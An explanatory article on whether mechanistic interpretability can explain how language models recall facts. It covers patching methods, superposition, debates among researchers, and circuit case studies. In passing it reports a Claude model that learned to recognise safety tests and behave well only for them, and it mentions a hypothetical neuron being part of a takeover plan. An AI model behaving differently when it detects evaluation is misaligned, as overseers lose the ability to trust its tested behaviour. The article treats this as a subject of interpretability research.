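# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Explain How Language Models Recall Facts?

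## What has to be explained when a model says where the Eiffel Tower is

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, step by step, the computations inside a neural network. One of its standard test cases is factual recall. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a language model continues with "France". The prompt does not contain the answer and no programmer typed it in, so the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, must hold it in some form. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (Eiffel Tower), a relation (is located in the country) and an attribute (France). Factual recall means producing the attribute from the weights rather than from the prompt.

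Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The paper counts a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. For recall, this demanding standard would mean knowing in advance what the model will answer about a landmark nobody has tried, or which change to the weights would make it answer "Italy" for the Eiffel Tower without affecting any other answer.

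### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all of this research is on the decoder-only transformer, the design behind the GPT models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in a common notation. The Eiffel Tower prompt passes through those parts as follows.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, an old model still used in many recall experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A rare name may be split into several tokens, but treating each word as one token is harmless here and gives eight positions, from "The" to "of". Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2, that row is a list of 1,600 numbers. The model combines the row with information about the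 token's position in the sentence to form the starting vector at that position.

From there on, each layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, which starts as the original embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and GPT-3 has 96, and each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP part.

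Only attention moves information between positions. For the current position, each attention head computes attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, which sum to one. It then multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the current position's residual stream. One pair of matrices determines where the head copies from and another pair determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

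The MLP layer works on a single position. If x is the residual-stream vector there, the layer computes

MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

(leaving out a rescaling step and some constant terms). The matrix W_in turns the 1,600 numbers into a longer list, typically four times as long, so 6,400. The function g acts on each of these numbers separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest alone. What comes out of g are the activations of the layer's neurons, and W_out turns them back into a vector of 1,600 numbers for the residual stream. The same formula also works as a sum over neurons:

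MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₆₄₀₀w₆₄₀₀

Here n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 and w₁ is its row of W_out. Each neuron has a pattern that makes it active (a column of W_in) and a fixed vector that it contributes in proportion to its activation. This resembles a memory with keys and values, a comparison that Ferrando and colleagues trace to work from 2021, and it is why MLP layers are a natural place to look for a model's facts. If some neuron became active only at the end of "Eiffel Tower", and its row of W_out pushed the answer towards "France", the fact would be stored in one place where we could read it. Early work made the least progress on MLP layers. The 2021 framework left them out of most of its analysis, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness.

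After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "of", by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities (it raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all), and "France" should have one of the highest.

Part of the explanation follows from this wiring, without any experiments. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so "Tower" is the first position where the whole name is available. The vector there is the same whether the sentence continues "is in the country of" or "is in the city of", so the choice between France and Paris has to happen at a later position. Since the prediction comes from the vector at "of", attention heads must carry something about the tower to that position, either directly or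 through the words between. The wiring doesn't determine what they carry. It could be little more than the identity of the landmark, or it could be a set of facts about it that the MLP layers have already looked up.

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example of how the second possibility might work, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there combines the two names and adds associated facts, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries these facts to the last position, where they make "basketball" a more likely next word. In the simplest imaginable case, a single weight holds the association. Beckmann says explicitly that this account is simplified, since it omits the rescaling steps and gives every concept its own neuron.

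### Neurons, features and circuits

A model's internals are hard to interpret, mostly because neurons do not line up with concepts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether it was detecting some subtle feature these share, and it was not. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A researcher would learn very little from seeing it activate on "Eiffel Tower". Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections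 that nobody can consider individually.

So researchers tend to talk about features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example that the text concerns a landmark in Paris. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular set of proportions among the numbers in a vector. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three and loosely settle on defining features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular.

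The same paper offers the leading account of why neurons are polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space with many dimensions has room for this because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When many features were active at once, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80 percent of the time, it fitted in four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. This overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31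 along each neighbour, and the network can filter this out only if the features rarely occur together. Facts about particular landmarks rarely come up together, so they are plausible candidates for superposition. But these are toy networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and how far the hypothesis holds for large language models is still disputed.

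A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one task. The components were features in the original work on image models, but work on language models often uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are coarser. Researchers usually claim only that the subset is enough for the task, not that it is the smallest such subset.

### Two ways of looking inside

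Most of the evidence on recall comes from two tools or methods derived from them. One, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had skipped the later layers. The result is a ranking of the vocabulary at that layer. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top-ranked words might be function words in the early layers, then names of various countries, then "France". The layer where "France" first appears is not necessarily where the model finds the country.

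*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this method fails to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, the read-out from a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters shows nothing readable before layer 21. The paper's proposed explanation is that the same feature may have a different direction at different depths, and its remedy is to train a small correction for each layer. A layer may therefore contain the information even when "France" is missing from the read-out. Finding "France" there also doesn't show that later layers use it, and testing whether they do requires intervening in the computation.

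*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a way to find which parts of a model affect its output. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one, and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, replaces one value with the saved one, and measures how the output changes, repeating this for each layer or head of interest. Which parts this finds depends on how the prompts differ. If the prompt under study is "The Colosseum is in", values from "The Louvre is in" identify the parts that process the landmark. Swapping between "the city of" and "the country of" identifies the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. Values from an Italian translation identify the parts that process the language, but may miss the parts that recall the fact, because the model uses those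 for both sentences.

In an invented example, the second landmark is the Trevi Fountain, whose name also has two words, so the positions line up. The patch copies the output of one MLP layer, at the last word of the name, from the Eiffel Tower run into the Trevi Fountain run.

| Run | Logit of "France" | Logit of "Italy" | France minus Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, untouched | 14.0 | 9.0 | +5.0 |
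| Trevi Fountain, untouched | 8.0 | 12.0 | −4.0 |
| Trevi Fountain, with the patch | 9.2 | 11.4 | −2.2 |

The two untouched runs lie 9 points apart, and the patch covers 1.8 of them, or 20 percent. The share is smaller when measured in probabilities. Counting only these two countries, the patch raises "France" from 1.8 to 10.0 percent, which is about 8 percent of the way to the 99.3 percent in the Eiffel Tower run. Both figures are correct. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to six billion parameters, found that the choice of measure and the way of corrupting the prompt can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

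The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a value from the Eiffel Tower run into the Trevi Fountain run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring "France" back, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original value was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show that the two tests can give different results. In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises "Prize". Damaging either one makes the answer fail. But in a run on random words, restoring only the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron's activation brings the answer back, so this test makes the neuron look like the whole mechanism.

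A restored value already contains the results of all the computation upstream of it. This is a serious problem for studying factual recall, because a patch that brings back "France" may have hit the place where the model looks up the country or a place the answer only passes through afterwards. Causal tracing, the variant behind the best-known claims about where facts are located, blurs the subject with random noise instead of using a second prompt, but it has the same problem. Tests of necessity can make an important component look minor, because other heads sometimes take over when a researcher disables one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

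### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Anyone who downloads an open model has all its weights and can record every activation on any prompt, so it is fair to ask what is left to explain.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights are like the binary file that the machine executes, and the activations are like the contents of its memory. Someone who has the binary can run the program and watch each byte change without knowing what the program does. One can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, it doesn't help to know that the weight between position 812 of the residual stream and neuron 3,040 is 0.07 unless one also knows what that position and that neuron represent.

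The individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, and get a model with different weights and identical behaviour. The trained weights are therefore one of infinitely many ways to write the same function, so an explanation has to be about something that the rotation doesn't change.

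Even with a much smaller model, researchers can have all the weights without understanding how it works. Researchers trained a small transformer to do addition modulo a fixed number, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock. They had all of its weights from the start, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that people understood the network's method, which was based on Fourier transforms, only in retrospect. A language model has many more weights. With the dimensions above, each of the 48 MLP layers in the largest GPT-2 has about 20 million.

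Running the model does not explain it either, because each run shows only what the model predicts for one prompt, and there are far too many possible prompts to go through. Olah hopes for a description that covers all of them without listing them, as source code does for a program, though he does not expect it to be short.

### Four questions

"Explaining recall" can therefore mean answering any of four questions, and a result that answers one may leave the others unanswered. Later sections specify which question each result answers.

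One question is what *route* the information takes, meaning which positions and layers it passes through on its way from "Eiffel Tower" to "France". Part of the answer follows from the model's architecture, and patching whole residual-stream vectors, one position and one layer at a time, can fill in more. A good answer would identify roughly the layer at which the information that matters moves from the last word of the name to the end of the prompt.

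A finer question is which attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or features carry the information. One method is to patch them one at a time. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can also calculate how much each component at the last position adds to the logit of "France". But this calculation would miss an MLP layer at the position of "Tower" that supplied the country, because that layer adds nothing directly to the prediction at "of". It attributes the whole contribution to whatever carried or processed the information later.

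An explanation must also include the *rule* by which the weights turn this name into this attribute. Knowing that MLP layer 10 matters only narrows the search to 20 million weights. With such a rule, we could explain what in the incoming vector the layer responds to, why its response yields France for this name and Italy for another, and what it would do with a name nobody had tried. Even the form of the rule is not obvious. Beckmann notes that any matrix multiplication can be read in two mathematically equivalent ways, as detecting patterns in the input or as retrieving stored vectors. He suggests measuring how far a single input feature dominates each output feature, since he expects retrieval to depend on few inputs and pattern detection on many. He leaves open the empirical question of whether trained networks divide neatly along that line.

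The most ambitious question is whether someone could make an inventory of every fact the model has stored by using the weights alone, without prompting it. The association between the tower and France is in the weights even while the model is processing a recipe for soup. Beckmann compares it to a standing belief, as opposed to one that is active at the moment. Patching cannot reach the association in that state because each patch tests only the prompts somebody chose. Even ten thousand successful patches on different landmarks would not reveal the facts that nobody thought to ask for.

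## The main answers to whether recall can be explained

Nobody has produced a complete list of the facts a large language model can recall, and researchers disagree about whether anybody ever will. Some expect to explain even the largest models completely. Others have given up on complete explanations and want partial ones that are good enough to use. Sceptics think the field's successes depend on small models and convenient tasks. Most of these arguments are about neural networks in general, so their implications for factual recall have to be inferred.

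### Networks consist of parts that people can understand

Olah and colleagues set out the optimistic view in their 2020 paper, which described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. They took cellular biology as their model, examining single neurons and even single weights rather than looking for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They found the network surprisingly approachable at that scale. Neurons seemed understandable, including some that had at first looked impossible to interpret, and the connections between them seemed to form meaningful algorithms. They called these claims speculative, and their evidence came from image recognition.

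There is a general reason to expect something similar elsewhere. One reader of Olah and colleagues pointed out that a trained network is coupled to the real world, so taking it apart means recovering structure that the world already has. This applies well to factual recall, because the training text reflects where the tower is. But the model's record of that location may not be compact or easy to find.

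In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described the aim of interpretability as the equivalent of an MRI scan precise enough to fully reveal what goes on inside a model. He would bet strongly that a reliable diagnostic scan will exist within five to ten years, even for very advanced models. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems".

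He argues from the field's recent progress. Researchers were stuck for a while because most neurons in language models looked like a jumble. Then they found that sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list) could pick out cleaner concepts. After that they began to trace how features combine into circuits. One of these circuits recalls the capital of the state containing Dallas by getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A year before he wrote, nobody could trace such steps or identify millions of concepts in a model.

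Amodei acknowledges that much remains to be found. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found would be roughly 3 percent of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expects there are millions. With so much left, recent progress is weak evidence that the rest can be explained. Methods may well find common concepts first, in which case a model's knowledge of minor landmarks would be among the things nobody has found yet.

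Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a bolder argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes its four steps in *I Can See Everything*. First, networks learn by one principle rather than two, so nothing stops researchers from studying them by ordinary science. Second, with current models and tools, that science goes much better than most people expect. Third, the work gets easier as researchers understand more. Fourth, in a step Cammarata marks as highly speculative, studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what we need.

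With the claim about one principle, Cammarata rejects superposition, at least as an important cause of polysemantic neurons. He believes that when a neuron responds to several things, the network is treating them as similar. In his example, a neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection between the first and last of these is clear only to someone who knows the history. If this holds generally, a neuron that responds to the Eiffel Tower and to several apparently unrelated things has a description that covers them all, and researchers only have to find it.

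Cammarata also thinks that larger models are easier to understand. They learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Each neuron that researchers understand also limits what the others can mean, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that interests them. He bases this on preliminary audits of neurons in current models, and a companion paper is still to come.

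Even a perfect set of neuron labels would not fully explain recall. A label such as "responds to landmarks in Paris" describes what activates a neuron, but not how the neuron then affects the answer. Cammarata seems to agree. In a passage that the newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes neurons less as nouns than as gates, which let some things through and keep others out.

Both men work for companies that would profit if they are right. Amodei hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic an advantage in industries that value explanations for decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents the field as a way to engineer frontier AI systems, and investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. These financial interests are not an argument against their claims, but Olah, who also works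 at Anthropic, has been more guarded. In a remark that Hyperdimensional reprints, he says that a large fraction of the neural network universe may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Partial understanding is the realistic aim

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for something close to the optimists' goal. In an interview on the race to read AI minds, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy workings to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, sums up Nanda's view more strongly, calling the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

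His team at Google DeepMind made this its policy in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports that it has turned from complete reverse engineering to whatever work it thinks will most help advanced AI go well, and it wants more researchers who share its goals to do the same. The team sees real progress over the past few years, including useful applications to safety, but notes that all of it came from highly incomplete understanding. Near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach to the team.

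Researchers who aim at full understanding also struggle to tell whether they are making progress. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured success by how closely a small number of features could reproduce the original activations. A perfect match seemed unrealistic, and it was unclear what a smaller but still non-zero error meant. Explanations of recall would have the same problem. If a proposed explanation reproduces the model's answer for 95 landmarks out of 100, the other five might be noise, or the model might recall them by a different mechanism, and we couldn't tell which from the score. The team's remedy is the proxy task, a concrete task chosen so that success on it should change your mind about progress towards the final goal. For recall, the task might be to predict from a model's internals which landmarks it will get wrong.

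Nanda raised another problem in response to Cammarata's essay, which he did not consider a significant update to the big picture, IBTimes UK reports. Understanding some of what a neuron does is far from guaranteeing that the explanation is complete. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The number of possible combinations supports his point, since a single MLP layer with 6,400 neurons has about 20 million pairs of neurons, not counting triples or combinations with other layers. In a more ordinary case, a prompt might ask which country the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas is in. The neurons for the tower and for the city may each be well understood, but the model still has to answer "the United States" when both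 are active.

Partial understanding can still be useful. The team's motivating example comes from Anthropic, where a Claude model had learned to recognise safety tests and behave well for them. Researchers partly removed the problem by subtracting one direction from the model's activations, without needing a full account of the computation that caused it. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this simple technique did better than more complex ones. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations. A probe that could read the country at the word "Tower" would tell us something about how the fact moves through the model, but not how the weights produce that country.

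The team concedes that the optimists' research toward more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, and it doesn't want that research to stop.

Some researchers think the compromise is unstable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that competition between projects undermines it. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, yet people judge it against methods that don't require that work, so the projects that survive are those that scored well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* keeps the larger goal and proposes starting with small models. It argues that researchers could reach an interpretable GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, if they had good measures of interpretability to optimise for. The post admits that neurons and connections picked at random from a whole model are generally much harder to interpret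 than those in the circuits researchers isolate.

The complaint about scores is partly justified if the aim is to learn how a model gets from "Eiffel Tower" to "France", because a tool can pass its proxy task without improving our understanding of that process.

### The successes will not carry over to large models

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole approach rests on a mistaken assumption about what neural networks are like. Other critics have made further points. Their combined case, applied to recall in a system like GPT-4, is as follows.

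1. Most of the detailed explanations concern small models.
2. They concern simple tasks, which researchers picked for the purpose.
3. Each explanation takes a great deal of skilled human labour.
4. Larger models have more parts, so they will take more labour still.
5. No description short enough for a person to grasp captures what a large model does.
6. Therefore the present methods will not explain how such a model recalls facts.

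Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and if they are true, the project looks like it would require too many resources. Only premise 5 could make it look impossible. It combines an empirical claim about how far trained networks can be compressed with a requirement that explanations be short.

The claims about small models and simple tasks describe what researchers have done so far and don't show what they can do. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite DeepMind's 2023 work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as a warning about both labour and scale. Finding components involved in one task took months of intensive effort, and these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* jokes that researchers studying induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, may be on track to reverse-engineer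 a language model's version of regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors. The same post describes such remarks as feelings rather than real arguments, and factual recall is a less trivial target. Still, "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" is also an easy case because it has a famous subject, a clear relation and a one-word answer. An explanation that works there may fail for a less famous subject, such as an obscure chapel.

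Whether larger models take more labour to explain depends on how they store facts. If a model looks up every landmark in the same way, one explanation of the lookup covers them all, and a model that knows ten times as many landmarks need not take ten times as long to explain. If it stores each fact differently, the work grows with every fact. We can't determine which is the case by counting parameters. Explaining a model may also come to require less human labour. Amodei says that Anthropic is working on ways to automate the search for circuits, and Hyperdimensional explains that Cammarata would leave much of the work to AI agents.

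The premise about short descriptions matters more. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model could probably have been orders of magnitude more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago. A summary can keep the main patterns but drop the exceptions, where risks often arise.

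Few facts follow from a general rule. Nobody could work out from a principle that one Paris is in France and another is in Texas. Suppose that a model knows which of 200 countries each of a million landmarks is in, that the countries are equally likely, and that the names give no hint of the country. Recording the right country takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, per landmark, which adds up to about 7.6 million bits, or nearly a megabyte, for a single relation. Real names do contain hints, which lowers the figure, but the answers still wouldn't fit in a paragraph.

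There may still be a short explanation of how the model looks up facts, just as two sentences can explain how to use a telephone directory that nobody could summarise. The premise is therefore strong evidence against an inventory of facts short enough for a person to remember, but hardly any evidence against a brief statement of the rule that turns a name into a country.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that there may be no such rule to state. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules, and they say it is only an assumption that a model reasons by processes a human can grasp. They are right, though experiments can test that assumption for one behaviour at a time. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which is called representation engineering. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he also has a stake in the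 outcome.

*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* goes further, suggesting that an advanced agent's interactions with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no more efficient way to predict them than to let them happen. This argument has little bearing on recall, because completing a sentence with one word is a much simpler process that involves a fixed number of layers and no environment.

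Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, went further in an October 2024 talk organised by the Future of Life Institute. He said he did not think we would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although we might get some interesting clues. He had more hope of getting AIs to reach their answers through a process that breaks down into interpretable parts. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, reports the remark without his reasons, so it adds his authority to the sceptics' case but no new premise.

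### Where the three camps part

The camps' practical goals are more alike than their slogans. Anthropic's target of detecting most problems by 2027 doesn't require a complete account of any model. The Google DeepMind team and Hendrycks and Hiscott both like methods that adjust a pattern spread over many neurons, which doesn't require knowing the full circuit.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that an explanation leaves something out. A comment on Olah and colleagues' work raised the concern that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95 percent of the weights while missing something important in the other 5 percent. Cammarata expects the unexplained part to get easier to understand as the rest is explained. Nanda accepts an incomplete explanation as long as it isn't expected to provide a guarantee, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the most important cases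 to fall in the unexplained part. For recall, a researcher could work out how a model looks up facts about well-known landmarks, then test whether that explanation predicts its answers, including its mistakes, about rare ones.

They disagree more sharply about size, since Cammarata thinks larger models are easier to explain and the sceptics think they are harder. To test this, one could apply the same procedure to a small and a large model from the same family, using randomly chosen neurons and facts, and compare how well the explanations predict each model's behaviour. Random selection matters because hand-picked examples would not address the sceptics' complaint about convenient tasks.

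Experiments can't settle whether an explanation of recall has to be one that a person can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind an explanation that a person can grasp and work with, ideally within short-term memory. Amodei describes AI systems that already label features for Anthropic, and no person will read a catalogue of a billion concepts. Researchers might produce an account of the lookup that nobody could read but that a program could consult about any landmark. Anyone who equates understanding with the ability to predict should count that account as an explanation, provided that the program does more than rerun the model.

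## What circuit analysis has explained so far, and how a circuit is tested

Researchers have explained a handful of transformer behaviours in about as much detail as one could want for factual recall. None of these behaviours depends on a fact about the world, but they show how detailed an explanation can be, and researchers developed most of the tests for circuits while studying them.

### Continuing a pattern from earlier in the prompt

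A language model given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" is likely to continue with "sat on the mat". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues traced this kind of copying to pairs of attention heads in small transformers with two layers and no MLPs.

1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head in layer 1 copies information about the preceding word into the residual stream. The vector at "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
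2. At the second "cat", an induction head in layer 2 compares the current word with what the previous-token head left at each earlier position. The match is at "sat", so that position gets most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies "sat" from there to the current position, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next word.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps give "on", then "the". The mechanism also explains why induction heads appeared in two-layer models but not one-layer models. An induction head can only match information that another head added in an earlier layer.

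*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. The model cannot have memorised a random sequence during training, so a head that does this must be applying a rule that works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues contrast this with memorising a fixed table of which words follow which.

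It is less certain how much induction heads explain in larger models. Language models generally predict words late in a text better than words near the start, because they have more context, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads might be responsible for most of this improvement. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. They consider the causal evidence strong for small models without MLPs, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on artificial sequences. Disabling all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance,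 so something besides induction heads must have contributed.

Researchers have also begun to explain how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. They proved that when a simplified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head.

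### A circuit in GPT-2 small and its three scores

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for a larger circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They studied a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On 100,000 such sentences with random names, places and objects, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

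A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues claim that the model does much the same with 26 attention heads of seven kinds. They found these heads by working backwards from the answer using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads.

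Three *name mover heads* at the end of the prompt copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) reduce their attention to "John", which they would otherwise be as likely to copy as "Mary". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. They get this information from the second "John", where *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John". *Induction heads*, together with *previous token heads*, provide the same information there, which surprised Wang and colleagues because induction heads were known for continuing patterns. There are nine heads of these last three types. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps to limit the training loss from confident mistakes. The last eight are *backup name mover heads*, which normally do something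 else but copy the name if the regular name movers fail.

To check this account, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. One is *faithfulness*, meaning that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but not the information about which name occurs twice. With only the circuit intact, the right name still scored about 3.10 higher than the wrong one, which is 87 percent of the whole model's 3.56.

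A circuit can be faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits for the same task and that either is enough. A researcher who has found only one of them will get a perfect score. *Completeness* guards against this. If M is the model, C the circuit and F the average preference for the right name, then for any set K of heads in the circuit the difference

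|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should deteriorate together when they lose the same heads. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, far more than Wang and colleagues could test. Random sets gave small differences, and so did whole classes of heads. But when they built up sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, almost the entire original preference. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and the sets that exposed it usually had no obvious interpretation.

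*Minimality* is the test of whether the circuit contains only heads it needs. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing that head changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original preference. So every head contributes, though some contribute very little.

They also scored a cruder circuit that lacked the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but removing random sets of heads was enough to show it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence on its own.

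The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model selects the name that occurs only once, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

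Wang and colleagues never intervened on the MLP layers while testing the circuit, so all 12 kept running in every version. This is the biggest gap for factual recall, because the MLP layers are where one would first look for facts. In a preliminary experiment, removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. They explained much of how attention routes a name to the answer but left open what the MLP layers contribute.

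### A network explained almost completely

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains the small clock-arithmetic network mentioned earlier, and its explanation is the most complete so far. The network adds modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and training used 30 percent of them.

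The network turns addition into rotation. Its embedding matrix represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. This gives the angle of the sum. From there, the output weights compute approximately

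logit of c = α₁ cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅ cos(w₅(a + b − c))

for each possible answer c. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the α's are fixed weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. The correct answer reaches the maximum at every frequency, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113, and no other answer does.

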